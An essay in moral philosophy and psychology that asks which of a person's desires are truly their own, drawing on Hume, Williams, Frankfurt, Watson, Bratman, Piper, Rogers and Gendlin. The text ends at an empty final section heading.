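If the self is a bundle, no one part of it is the true self, and a woman's lifelong love of teaching and her passing wish for a biscuit both belong to it. Scholars disagree about how firmly Hume held the bundle view. Cottrell (2015), in *Minds, Composition, and Hume's Skepticism in the Appendix*, takes him to claim only that a mind is a bundle as far as we can conceive it, and Pears (1993), in *Hume on Personal Identity*, discusses why he retracted his account in the *Treatise*'s appendix. But giving up the bundle view would not by itself show which part of a person is the true self.

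Hume comes closer to the idea of a true self when he discusses blame. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he argues that actions are soon over, so a person deserves blame for one only if it came from something "durable or constant" in them. He thinks this explains why people blame a hasty act less than a deliberate one, and why repentance wipes out a crime if the person has really reformed. Hume would therefore be lenient about the polite waiter's one outburst, perhaps more lenient than the customers should be. He would be much harder on a cruel wedding speech that came from thirty years of resentment. Durability distinguishes what is deeply part of someone from what is passing, but it doesn't settle what they should do, because resentment can be durable too.

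### Ground projects

The desire-based self that Piper criticises is therefore a later construction, drawn partly from Bernard Williams's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of that work tries to show how people can theorise about morality without becoming alienated from their deepest values and projects. Williams called the projects that give people a reason to go on living "ground projects". Scripter's *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living* quotes his remark that people usually have a "nexus" of them, so life would lose its meaning only if they lost all or most of them.

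In his essay *Persons, Character and Morality*, Bernard Williams writes that ground projects, the concerns that propel someone through life, may be fairly everyday ones. For one woman, they might be her children, her allotment and the choir she has sung in since she was twenty. If the choir closed, she would grieve, but she would still have reasons to get up in the morning. These desires matter to her in a way that a craving for a cigarette doesn't, however strong. Without any of them, she would have little reason to care what happened to her next year, or to plan for it.

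Ground projects are therefore a much better candidate for a person's true self than whichever desire is strongest at the moment, but they still leave something out. Scripter argues that they can't be the only source of meaning in life, or even the main one, because joy in living doesn't depend entirely on what people have undertaken to do. Piper notes in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that, for Williams, a ground project may be altruistic and even require self-sacrifice, but may also conflict radically with morality. For example, a man's ground project could be to ruin his brother's life, which would be a terrible reason to go on living.

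### How much can a Humean criticise?

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams starts with the simple theory that a person has a reason to do something if it will satisfy one of their desires. He calls it "sub-Humean", because Hume's own views were more complex, and uses an example to correct it. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. His belief explains why he might mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but he has no reason to drink it. He only thinks he does. Williams concludes that a desire gives someone no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person wrongly thinks the action would help satisfy it.

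A man who wants gin stops wanting to drink what is in a bottle when he smells that it is petrol, but he still wants gin. Hume had used a similar example, in which he longs for a fruit he thinks is delicious and stops when someone convinces him that it isn't. *What might superintelligences value?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, overlooks such cases when it describes the Humean view as holding that learning more about the world shouldn't change one's desires. A reader replied with the gin example.

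Hume went too far the other way when he claimed that passions yield the moment people see their mistake. Many people know that flying is safe but are still terrified of it. By Williams's test, a fear that remains after the person learns the truth doesn't depend on the false belief, so a Humean has to criticise it on other grounds. One is that the fear may keep the person from something they badly want, such as visiting a sister in Australia.

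Other wants don't depend on a mistake. Suppose the man at the wedding plans a cruel speech because he thinks the guests will laugh. His wife tells him, correctly, that they will be appalled. He drops the speech, since it would embarrass him and not his brother, but he still wants to hurt his brother and starts thinking about how to do it at Christmas. He resents his brother for having done better in life, and he is right that his brother has.

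A Humean can still give him a lot to think about. In Williams's account, deliberation includes imagining what something would be like, and people can lose a desire that way. If the man pictures his brother's face during the speech, he may find he doesn't want to see it. He can also ask how this want fits with others, such as his love for their mother, and which matters more to him. Williams counts personal loyalties, habits of feeling and ways of evaluating things along with ordinary desires, so most people have plenty to reason from.

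But deliberation has to start from something the person already cares about. If the man thought it all through and hurting his brother conflicted with nothing he cared about, Williams would have to accept that he had no reason to stop wanting to hurt him. Williams accepts a similar conclusion about someone who needs medicine but has no interest at all in staying healthy. He adds that such a complete lack of interest is a strong assumption, and that people seldom think they know it to be true of anyone. That is fair, and it makes the conclusion less alarming in practice. Kant would still reply that the brother has a claim not to be hurt, whatever the man cares about.

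### The man who turns on radios

The objection so far is that Humeans can't condemn some bad wants. The American philosopher Warren Quinn argued that they also can't explain why a want should count in favour of anything. In his best-known example, which Smithies and Weiss discuss in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Quinn imagines being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss add that his actions are intentional, not reflexes. He will go into a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives.

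Quinn thinks the state may explain why the man turns on a particular radio but gives him no reason to do it. He says this is true even when the man would lose nothing by turning it on, which rules out the possibility that he has a small reason but better things to do. Smithies and Weiss imagine the man reflecting that he doesn't enjoy turning on radios, that it helps no one, and that the fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in its favour.

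This is a problem for anyone who defines desire by its direction of fit. When the man sees that a radio is off, he tends to try to change that, so by this definition he wants it on. If wanting something always gives people some reason to get it, he has a reason to turn on every silent radio he passes. The problem is less serious for Hume, because he thinks most passions begin with the prospect of pleasure or pain, and the man expects neither from the radios.

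Smithies and Weiss reply that the man doesn't really desire to turn on radios. They hold that desiring something disposes a person to *feel* attracted to it, or averse to its absence, and that desires give reasons only because they are dispositions to have such feelings. The man has a desire only in the broad sense of the word, which, as the philosopher Ashley Shaw notes, covers any state of motivation. This diagnosis is plausible, because turning on radios would no longer be pointless if he began to enjoy the click of the switch.

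The reply separates a desire's power to move someone from its power to justify what they do, but many Humeans hoped that one account of desire could cover both. It also seems to give reasons to some people who don't have them and to deny them to some who do. Watson's squash player feels strongly attracted to hitting his opponent, so he would have some reason to do it, though no doubt better reasons not to. A depressed father, on the other hand, might get up every morning to make breakfast for his children and feel nothing about it. If he is no longer even disposed to feel drawn to their being fed, his desire gives him no reason to feed them. On the view that Copp and Sobel call Humean subjectivism, desires are the only source of reasons, so he would have no reason to make breakfast unless some other desire gave him one. A Humean could say that he still has the disposition and that depression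 hides it, but this gets harder to believe the longer the depression lasts.

A Humean could instead require that a want fit with the person's other wants. Wanting to learn Italian may fit with someone's love of opera and her plan to retire to Bologna. The radio man's urge fits with nothing else he cares about, and he would lose nothing if it disappeared. But suppose he also had urges to collect radios, read about radios and move to a town with more radios, and felt nothing about these either. His urges would then support one another, but turning on radios would make no more sense than before.

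It is also unclear why anyone should care about coherence. If people should make their wants coherent only because they want to, someone who doesn't mind being inconsistent can ignore the requirement. If they should do it whether they want to or not, reason can criticise what people want even when they have the facts right. Hume denied this, though he may have been wrong.

### Both of the student's wants are his

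On a desire-based view of the self, the ambition of Rogers's student to be a doctor and his wish to be done with chemistry were both his own. He got the ambition from his parents, but many people get their love of music that way too, and a want can come from someone else without resting on a false belief. The student's ambition may have rested on one, since he believed that he valued medicine himself. When he discovered that he didn't, he seems to have stopped wanting to be a doctor, like the man who smells the petrol. But if another student learned the same facts about his childhood and still wanted to be a doctor, a Humean could not say that the ambition was any less his own.

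Williams discusses a similar family, from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's relatives insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams finds it very plausible that claims like the family's are false, since Owen could not come to want to enlist by reasoning from anything he already cares about. But if Owen came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, Williams thinks he would then have a motive of his own, and his relatives could truthfully say that he had a reason. Rogers's student has already absorbed his family's values, as Owen would have if his relatives had persuaded him, so Williams's theory gives him much less protection than it gives a son who resists.

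Before the counselling, most of a Humean's ways of ranking wants would have favoured medicine. The student's ambition was strong enough to survive repeated failures. He presumably felt drawn to being a doctor, and the ambition may well have been calm and settled. So much of his life depended on it that it could have been a ground project, and it probably fitted his other plans better than his reluctance did. If he was still right to give it up, a Humean needs another way to rank his wants. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed looking at which desires a person wants to have.

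## Can desires about desires settle which wants are one's own?

Frankfurt made his proposal in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. Frankfurt focuses mainly on what he calls second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. Some second-order desires are not volitions. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can know what the craving is like. The doctor has no wish to take the drug, and he may even arrange things so that he can't.

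Frankfurt then describes three addicts who have the same physiological addiction and cannot resist it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. Frankfurt thinks that by forming this volition the addict makes the desire to refrain "more truly his own" and withdraws himself from the craving. Philosophers call this identification, meaning whatever makes a motive the person's own rather than a force acting on them. This explains how the addict can say that something other than himself makes him take the drug, even though the craving is in his own mind. Frankfurt writes, in a passage Scanlon quotes, that a person is no more to be identified with everything that goes on in their mind than with everything that goes on in their body.

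The second addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton. He may have the same two conflicting desires, and he may be clever about getting the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Animals and very young children are wantons too. Frankfurt thinks that an adult who was entirely wanton would not be a person, however well he could reason.

The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and he would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. In Frankfurt's view, his will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But he takes the drug freely, and may be responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own.

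This gives a Humean a way to tell which desires are a person's own, which strength, calmness and coherence did not. The unwilling addict's craving can be his strongest desire and still not be his in the sense that matters. The theory also seems to need only desires and enough reason for people to notice what is moving them.

### The regress

Suppose a smoker wants her craving not to move her. It isn't obvious why this desire should have more authority than the craving. Being about the craving doesn't give it authority, just as wanting her neighbour to stop wanting to play the drums gives her no authority over her neighbour. Watson objects that second-order volitions are themselves simply desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". A person could be a wanton about her second-order volitions too, and not care which of them won.

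Suppose a desire is someone's own only if they have a higher-order desire in its favour. If the higher-order desire must also be their own, they need a third-order desire to make the second-order one theirs, then a fourth-order desire, and so on, so no finite number of desires is ever enough. If it needn't be, then a desire that isn't their own can make another desire theirs, which is hard to believe.

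Frankfurt saw that the series could go on. Only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue", he says, keep people from refusing to identify with any desire until they have formed a further desire about it. But he thinks they can stop without being arbitrary. Suppose a man wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt says this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so if someone asks whether he wants to want to want to concentrate, the man can properly answer that the question doesn't arise.

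Piper asks what grounds the man has for deciding this. If he has none, his commitment is arbitrary after all. She argues that being too tired to examine a desire further doesn't give it authority, just as refusing to consider someone's point of view doesn't show that one has won the argument. Her example is a person whose deepest desire is to spend the evenings howling at the moon. He wants to howl for its own sake, not to relax or annoy anyone, and we can suppose that he also wants this desire to move him and has no reservations about it. Most people accept a desire for friendship without asking for a reason, but they would ask why he wants to howl. The structure of his desires can't explain the difference, since he may be as decisive about howling as anyone is about friendship.

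Piper then presents the Humean with a dilemma. Whatever justifies stopping at some level of desire is either another desire or something else. If it is a desire, one can ask why that desire has authority, and stopping there is arbitrary. If it is something else, then that has the authority instead of the higher-order desires. Replying that these are simply the person's deepest desires doesn't help, because the howler can say the same.

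She also argues that if the Humean conception were correct, people who reflected on their desires would doubt the worth of all of them and fall into a kind of moral paralysis. Since most people act decisively, she concludes that the conception is wrong about their psychology. This argument is less convincing than the dilemma. People may act decisively because they rarely reflect that far, or because a desire can move them even when they have no idea how to justify it.

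The dilemma does less damage to Frankfurt's theory if the theory is meant only to explain which desires belong to a person, because it may then not need to justify them. The howler has shown no reason why he should howl, but his wish to howl still seems thoroughly his own. Frankfurt allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly. But Watson's objection still applies, because a second-order desire can be as alien to someone as a craving.

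### Wholeheartedness and love

In his later lectures, published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005), Frankfurt described identification as the default. People accept most of their desires without noticing, some gladly and others "in weary resignation". They push a few away and refuse to let them count as reasons. A person is wholehearted when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by and no higher-order desire conflicts with it. This stops the regress, because the absence of conflict isn't another desire that needs approval.

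Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that Frankfurt's replies solve the regress but argues that they fail as criteria for being a person, because identification is too strong and satisfaction too weak. Satisfaction could also be too weak to show that a motive is someone's own. For example, a man might be too timid to speak in meetings for twenty years, hating this about himself at first but eventually ceasing to mind. Nothing in him would then conflict with his timidity, so on Frankfurt's account it would be an authentic expression of who he is. Yet he may have stopped fighting it only because he was worn out, and Piper said that this kind of fatigue could not confer authority.

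Wholeheartedness can also be too much to ask. Feldman and Hazlett (*In Defense of Ambivalence*) deny that it is an ideal, because ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. A woman who emigrated at thirty may love her new country and still long to go home. Losing either feeling would make her more unified but might well leave her worse off, and both feelings seem to be really hers.

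The later theory does explain well why some desires give no reasons. Frankfurt imagines a father who is horrified by a sudden desire, coming from nowhere, to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt thinks it would be absurd to tell the father that he has a weak reason to kill his son and much stronger reasons not to. On his view, a desire by itself gives a person no reason to act, only the problem of whether to identify with it. The man who turns on radios could say the same about his urge, if it strikes him as a bizarre intrusion. But if he came to accept the urge, Frankfurt would have to give turning on radios some place, however low, among the man's priorities, even though the point of doing it would be no clearer than before.

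Frankfurt needs more than acceptance, and he finds it in caring and love. Someone may accept a desire to flick away a crumb without caring about doing so, and would not mind losing the desire. To care about something is to want to go on wanting it. Love is a kind of caring that people can't start or stop at will. Parents' love makes their children valuable to them and gives them reasons to act for the children's good. It doesn't usually come from a judgment that the children are exceptionally valuable. Frankfurt concludes that people can't work out what they should care about without first finding out what they do care about, which is a question of fact.

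Frankfurt in effect accepts that the series of justifications ends in something that has no justification. But he can deny that the ending is arbitrary in the way a whim is, since the father can't decide to stop loving his son. This is his best reply to Piper, and it fits how people talk about their children. It doesn't help with the howler, who might be just as unable to stop loving the moon. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* defends Frankfurt by arguing that critics who complain about missing normative foundations often overlook his aim of explaining how people avoid being passive in what they care about. But in the lectures Frankfurt also claims that practical reason gets its authority from love, so it is fair to ask him why a person should act on a terrible love.

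### Values instead of desires

Watson thinks Frankfurt was wrong to start with desires about desires. He argues that people deciding what to do don't usually ask which of their desires they want to be moved by, but which course of action is most worth pursuing. They can also come to value something they had never wanted. Suppose a woman reads about a shortage of foster carers and decides that fostering would be worth doing. She then wants to do it, and she wants this desire to prevail over her fondness for quiet evenings. This second-order volition results from her judgment about fostering and adds little to it. The same is probably true of the unwilling addict. He wants to be rid of his craving because he thinks the drug is wrecking his life, and this judgment makes his side of the conflict look like the right one.

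Watson thinks valuing motivates people separately from appetite and passion, but he doesn't treat the appetites as opposed to it. People value some activities only because they have an appetite for them. If someone eliminated hunger and fed everyone tasteless capsules, most people would think they had lost something good.

He answers the regress by arguing that a person can reject any of their values, but only from the standpoint of other values they still hold. Nobody can step back from all their values at once without losing every standpoint for judgment and, with it, their identity as an agent. An unwilling addict, by contrast, can completely disown his craving and still have a view about what to do.

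Piper replies that this only moves the regress from desires to values, an objection she repeats in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. The howler might say, calmly and without deceiving himself, that a good and defensible life for him consists of howling, which would make howling one of his values by Watson's definition. Calling his life defensible doesn't make it so, and Watson gives no test that the howler's life would fail.

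She also thinks Watson has not shown that the person stands on the side of reason. People may reproach themselves for giving in to desire, but they may also feel frustrated and alienated if they always do what they judge best, because they have ignored what they want. Appealing to reason to settle the matter is therefore as arbitrary as appealing to desire, unless there is some higher authority over both.

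Watson's point about standpoints answers part of this, because it shows that people depend on having some values in a way that they don't depend on any particular craving. But it doesn't follow that their values are the whole of who they are, or that any one value deserves to prevail. A woman may need some convictions to be an agent at all, but her conviction that she must never disappoint anyone may still be less truly hers than her longing to leave home. Values can also be hard to identify. Watson admits that some desires colour people's judgment while they last. During an affair, a man may sincerely believe that passion matters more than anything, although he didn't before and won't afterwards.

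### Policies

The American philosopher Michael Bratman explains commitment differently. The essays in his *Structures of Agency* begin with the fact that people form intentions and policies about their own deliberation. A teacher might decide that she will never treat her anger as a reason for punishing a pupil. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, places Bratman in the same hierarchical tradition as Frankfurt, because these self-governing policies are higher-order attitudes. But the policies also depend on people acting over long stretches of time, and they are subject to rational demands such as consistency.

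A policy has a better claim to authority than a wish does. If the teacher merely wished she were less angry, her wish would compete with her other desires. Her policy governs those desires by settling what she will count as a reason when she decides. It also connects the teacher who adopted it in September with the teacher who keeps to it on a bad afternoon in March. On Bratman's view, such connections help to make her one agent over time, which is why her policies can represent where she stands. Bratman explains what a decisive commitment does much more clearly than Frankfurt, who had said that it resounds.

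But a policy can organise someone's life around something bad. The man who resents his brother could have a settled policy of counting his brother's embarrassment in favour of any plan, and follow it consistently for thirty years. The policy would be thoroughly his own, but that wouldn't make it any better. Another example is a woman who resolved at eighteen, after a friend betrayed her, never to rely on anybody, and who has since refused to treat loneliness as a reason for doing anything. Her policy has given her life a great deal of continuity, but she may be keeping to it because she is still frightened.

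### Piper's highest norm

Piper thinks the regress stops at theoretical reason, the capacity people use to make sense of the world. On her Kantian view, the self is made up of norms that come from a person's society and govern thought, speech, feeling and behaviour. The highest of these norms disposes people to make their experience rationally intelligible. An experience is intelligible, in her sense, if a person can recognise it as an instance of more general concepts that fit together. For example, she can recognise a certain combination of drums, bass, saxophone and guitar as fusion, which is a kind of jazz, which is a kind of music. People understand their own actions in the same way. She argues that if they could not do this at all, they would have no unified self.

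In her view, this norm stops the regress because anyone who asks for a reason to do what is demonstrably rational already assumes that they should do what reason supports. The norm also explains why she shouldn't howl at the moon. She has a concept of how human beings behave, and regular howling is inconsistent with it. If she howled every evening, she would have to stop thinking of the howling as her own act or stop thinking of herself as human.

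Piper's evidence for this disposition is how people respond when their own behaviour doesn't make sense to them. She imagines someone who thinks of herself as fair and sympathetic but spreads damaging, unfounded gossip about people she dislikes. This person may deny it by calling it harmless speculation, rationalise it by saying that people with nothing to hide needn't worry, or dissociate herself from it by pleading that she is neurotic and can't help it. All these responses protect an appearance of coherence, and Piper thinks that people change their ways mainly when such responses fail.

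Dissociation resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict saying that the craving isn't really his. The addict is presumably right, while the gossip is making excuses. Piper observes that people who blame an irresistible impulse often promise that it will never happen again, without noticing the inconsistency. But the addict and the gossip could both sincerely want not to be moved as they are, so we can't use second-order volitions to tell an honest disavowal from a convenient one.

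Piper's theory has trouble when a person could become coherent in more than one way. The gossip could stop gossiping, or she could stop thinking of herself as kind and decide that she is ruthless and that her enemies deserve what they get. Piper could reply that the second picture would leave a lot unexplained, such as the gossip's real loyalty to her friends. This test is useful because it favours the picture that requires less denial. But suppose a man could live as a monk or as the father of a large family, and understand himself honestly and completely in either role. Consistency gives him no reason to prefer one life to the other. It doesn't even rule out howling for everyone. Piper's argument depends on a concept of human behaviour she absorbed from her own society, and someone who grew up among people who howled at every full moon would have a concept that the howling fitted perfectly.

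Understanding an action is also different from justifying it. Piper says that showing a disposition to be rationally intelligible provides an authoritative justification for keeping it. But a cruel man may understand his cruelty well, know where it came from and recognise it as typical of him. If he has never thought of himself as kind, he has no inconsistency to remove. Checking for consistency can usefully expose some self-deception, but it doesn't settle what anyone should want.

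### Where endorsements come from

All these theories are mainly about how a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person came to have them. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson considers the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from infancy to love the roles it gives them. These citizens might well have the desires they want to have and act on them, so Frankfurt's theory gives no grounds for calling them unfree. Watson thinks brainwashing needs a different account from compulsion, and he acknowledges that the problem affects his own theory too.

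Frankfurt doesn't think history matters. In his later lectures, he disagrees with Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters to the extent that they helped to produce them. Frankfurt holds that people take responsibility for their attitudes by identifying with them, whatever caused those attitudes. He had already said in 1971 that if somebody deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both might be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who each flick a switch for the same light, without knowing about each other, and are each fully responsible for turning it on.

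He is right that a cause outside the person doesn't discredit an endorsement. Every endorsement has causes, and a woman who learned to value honesty from her grandmother has no reason to disown it. But the example of the light switches is about responsibility. The willing addict could accept the whole argument and still be dismayed to learn that somebody had arranged for him to love his addiction.

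The trouble is clearest when two people have the same structure of desires. The unwilling addict hates his craving, struggles against it and wants it not to move him. Watson's man who thinks that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil may respond to them in the same way. Frankfurt has to count each man's resistance as more truly his own than the desire he resists. But if the second man learned his horror of sex from adults who terrified him as a child, it would be at least as plausible that the inclinations are his own and the horror is not.

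Watson partly answers this, because he doesn't count an attitude that rests only on upbringing, such as the aversion to divorce, among a person's values. But the man who blames the devil has absorbed the judgment that sex is evil along with the fear. If he calmly and sincerely affirms that judgment, Watson's theory has little basis for denying that it is one of his values.

It often helps to ask whether an endorsement would survive if the person learned how they came to have it, but the answer doesn't reliably show which desires are their own. People who have been thoroughly conditioned, like the citizens in Huxley's novel, might approve of their conditioning. And a man who learned that he got his generosity from a father he hated might reject it in disgust, but that wouldn't show that it had never been his.

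Rogers's student probably endorsed his ambition to be a doctor in every way these theories require. He had presumably made it his policy to keep going when chemistry went badly. If he noticed his reluctance at all, he would have seen it as the unwilling addict sees his craving, as an obstacle to what he really wanted. Rogers thought the student had adopted the endorsement itself from his parents, by introjection, and could discover this only by paying attention to feelings he had learned to ignore.

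## What did Rogers mean by the self one truly is?

The phrase "to be that self which one truly is" comes from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. Rogers (1961) borrowed it in *On Becoming a Person* to describe what his clients seemed to be aiming at once they felt free to choose. He thought that people who become what they truly are change more easily and stop minding that they feel differently from one day to the next, so he did not mean a finished self waiting to be uncovered. He thought that what truly belongs to a person is a way of finding out what is worth wanting, rather than any particular want.

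This way of finding out is the organismic valuing process, and it serves the actualising tendency, the only basic motive in Rogers's theory. According to the University of Vienna's *More on Congruence*, this tendency is an organism's inherent drive to develop all its capacities in ways that maintain or enhance it. It includes growing, using tools, reproducing and becoming more independent. It also draws people towards one another, because they need others to think well of them. Rogers believed that this need also makes them lose touch with their own valuing.

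### How people lose touch with their own valuing

Infants have little trouble knowing what they want. Rogers says that they like being held, hate sudden loud noises and are delighted to discover their toes. He also cites an experiment in which infants offered a range of plain foods chose a balanced diet over time. An infant may want security now and something new a minute later, and nobody else's opinion affects either preference. Rogers calls the source of a person's evidence about what is good their "locus of evaluation", and in infants it is internal.

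He then describes a small boy who pulls his baby sister's hair and enjoys hearing her wail. The boy hears that he is naughty and bad, perhaps gets a slap on the hand, and loses his parents' affection for a while. After many such episodes, he still pulls her hair and solemnly tells himself, "Bad, bad boy." He has introjected the judgment, which has changed his view of himself more than his behavior.

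Rogers called the terms on which a child can earn love "conditions of worth". In a thesis on Rogers's theory, MacDonald (1965) explains that children first need other people's regard, then need to regard themselves well, and then acquire conditions of worth. The second step explains why the boy scolds himself when he is alone. He now needs his own approval too, and he gives it on his parents' terms.

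These conditions shape the child's self-concept, his picture of "I" and "me". Suppose the boy comes to see himself as a kind brother. His pleasure in his sister's wails doesn't fit this picture, so it threatens him. Rogers thought people defend themselves against such experiences by denial or distortion. In denial, the boy doesn't notice that he enjoyed hurting her. In distortion, he notices something but misdescribes it, perhaps deciding that he was only teaching her to leave his toys alone. Some wants are also defensive impulses, motives whose function is to protect his picture of himself. He has one if he feels an urge to report his sister whenever she misbehaves, because her badness makes him look good.

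Adults who have lost touch with their own valuing cannot easily settle conflicts between their values. Rogers imagines a man who has learned from his community that the highest good is money, and from his church that it is love of his neighbour. He has never compared either idea with his own experience, so he can't discover which matters more to him. He also fears what would be left if he gave one up, so he holds both more rigidly.

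### How the medical student recovered

The student who kept failing chemistry went through the same steps. His parents' approval of medicine set a condition of worth, and once he saw himself as a future doctor, his dislike of chemistry threatened that self-image. He seems to have responded with denial, which would explain why his failures baffled him. Blaming unfair examiners would have been distortion, and a sudden urge to enrol in an even harder course to prove himself would have been a defensive impulse.

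Realising in counselling that he wasn't a failure may have let him admit the dislike. As long as his worth depended on becoming a doctor, he could not let himself notice that he didn't want to be one.

Rogers set out the conditions for this kind of change in 1959, and the University of Vienna's *The Theory of Psychotherapy* reproduces them. The client and therapist must be in contact. The client must be vulnerable or anxious because his self-concept doesn't match his experience, a state Rogers called "incongruence". The therapist must be congruent in the relationship, understand the client's point of view and feel unconditional positive regard for him. The client must also perceive, at least slightly, that the therapist understands and values him. The regard has to be unconditional because conditional regard caused the incongruence. If the counsellor values the student whether or not he becomes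 a doctor, the student doesn't need to hide his feelings to earn that regard.

The student may take over the counsellor's values just as he took over his parents'. Rogers tried to prevent this by not offering diagnoses, interpretations or advice, but he admitted that someone might show that he had subtly started the changes he observed. In his later paper, he replied that he had seen similar changes in the clients of therapists with very different personalities, and in the United States, Holland, France and Japan. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because therapists with different personalities may all admire frankness and independence. In a public dialogue with Rogers in 1965, the theologian Paul Tillich raised a related doubt about the freedom that therapy is supposed to provide. He questioned whether anyone is free enough to create it for someone else (*Theologian meets Psychotherapist*).

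### The same choice by different routes

A decision to study medicine can be true to oneself, though Rogers's example could suggest otherwise. His colleague Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and psychotherapist, showed why in *Values and the Process of Experiencing* (1967), where he imagines a young man in therapy who decides to apply to medical school. If the man has given in to his family and still resents them for it, Gendlin thinks the therapy has failed in this respect, however highly the therapist thinks of medicine. If he decided by working through his feelings about his family and his life, the therapy has succeeded. Two people can therefore reach the same "value-conclusion" by different processes, and Gendlin expects them to behave differently afterwards.

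In the better process he describes, a person first attends to an unclear feeling about a problem, which is as much a bodily sensation as a thought. More specific meanings then emerge from the feeling, and the problem starts to feel different. In one of his examples, a man wants to be free of artificial expectations but also wants various kinds of success. Asking himself why he wants success produces only theories, but when he attends to the desire itself, he finds that he is terrified of being "just another person among people". Much of what he took for ambition was fear, which in Rogers's terms looks like a defensive impulse. Once he has faced the fear, he might still want to succeed, but for different reasons.

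Gendlin warns against treating the relief of recognising a feeling as a reason to act on it. The relief shows only that the person has identified the feeling, and it often comes even when their situation turns out to be worse than they thought. The person may also later reverse the direction the feeling first suggested. A student who admits that he hates studying may decide to leave college and then find, perhaps before he has left, that he wants to study for reasons of his own. Rogers's student had good grounds to reconsider medicine when he noticed that he disliked chemistry, but he could not yet know what he would decide.

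### Which wants did Rogers trust?

Rogers took his distinction between three kinds of value from the American philosopher Charles Morris. Morris called preferences shown in behaviour "operative values". Even an earthworm has one if it chooses the smooth arm of a Y-shaped maze over the arm lined with sandpaper. "Conceived values" are preferences held as ideas, such as the belief that honesty is the best policy. Objective values are what is objectively preferable. Rogers mostly left these aside because he was describing how his clients' preferences changed, which a therapist can observe without first settling what is really worth preferring.

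Neither operative nor conceived values are automatically a person's own. A smoker who lights a cigarette shows an operative value, but she may be doing it to avoid noticing how anxious she is. If a woman believes in honesty because years of friendships have taught her that it works better than lying, her conceived value fits her experience. Rogers objected only to conceived values that people have never compared with their experience.

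Introjected values are general and rigid, while organismic valuing is specific and adjusts to new evidence. One of Rogers's trainee teachers felt that she should be very firm with a particular little boy and saw that he seemed to welcome it, but she didn't conclude that she should be firm with every child. Rogers also describes someone who expects to dislike a new book because a friend and two reviewers called it disappointing, but who would judge it by his own reactions if he read it.

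This gives Rogers a way to distinguish the unwilling addict from the man who blames the devil for his sexual inclinations, though both men's attitudes have the same structure. Rogers could ask what each man would learn from experience. The addict presumably opposes his desire for the drug partly because of what it has done to his health and his marriage. If the other man would be just as horrified by his inclinations however happy a sexual relationship made him and his partner, his horror is closed to experience and probably introjected.

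But Rogers was too quick to decide which values people had introjected. When he asked a class of prospective teachers what values they most wanted to pass on, several mentioned correct English, and one hoped that children would write their names in the upper right-hand corner, with the date underneath. Rogers was appalled and concluded that these students could have come to value such things only because the things had won them approval. But a teacher who loves well-made sentences might also have mentioned correct English. As Gendlin's medical example suggests, it is hard to tell from a value alone how someone came to hold it.

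Gendlin is also more careful about values that people learn from others. He distinguishes taking over a principle in a way that causes confusion and denial from adopting it on trust, expecting to find out later what it means in one's own life. He approves of the second, because people have to behave honestly long before they work out for themselves why honesty matters. A grandmother's rule about keeping promises can therefore be worth obeying even while it still feels foreign. Gendlin also denies that people's feelings exist apart from their culture, because what they feel already contains much of what they have learned.

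### The third drink

Rogers treats learning and foresight as part of the valuing process rather than as outside checks on it, so following that process doesn't mean doing whatever one feels like doing. When someone weighs the pleasure of a third drink against the morning after, Rogers counts the memory and the expected regret as part of what the person is experiencing now. In another of his examples, someone dislikes telling another person about negative feelings towards them but has learned that doing so helps a continuing relationship.

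For Rogers, a want doesn't have authority just because it isn't introjected, or taken over from other people. Authority comes from weighing all the relevant feelings, and a strong impulse is only one of them. A desire for a third drink may not come from anyone's parents, but other feelings can still outweigh it. Rogers can more easily explain what goes wrong when a drinker forgets the hangover than when a drinker remembers it vividly and drinks anyway.

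Rogers treats anger in the same way. Almost every client he saw feared that letting out their hidden feelings would be catastrophic. Rogers found that as they became able to feel hostile, lustful or lazy, they also noticed that they were loving and considerate, and the feelings balanced one another. The man at his brother's wedding could admit how much he resents his brother without making the cruel speech, and might discover some affection for him as well. Gendlin likewise insists that every feeling is all right to have, but not every action it seems to call for is all right to take.

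### The five propositions

Rogers summed up his theory in the 1964 paper in five propositions:

1. Human beings have an organismic basis for an organised process of valuing, which they share with other living things.
2. The process helps people enhance themselves to the degree that they are open to what they are experiencing.
3. One way to help someone become more open is a relationship in which another person prizes them as a separate individual, understands and values their experience, and leaves them free to feel it without threat.
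4. People who are becoming more open to their experience tend to move towards similar values.
5. These values favour their own development, the development of others in their community, and the survival and evolution of the species.

Tentative as he was about all five, he thought that researchers could test each of them to some degree, though perhaps not completely.

The first three claims could be true even if the last two were false. A person might be very good at sensing what develops him and have no interest in anyone else. Rogers claimed, based on his clinical experience, that this doesn't happen. As his clients changed, they tended to place less value on pretence, "oughts" and pleasing others, and more on self-direction, acceptance of others and close relationships. He did not find that one client came to value fraud and murder while another came to value self-sacrifice.

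### Between Kant and Hume

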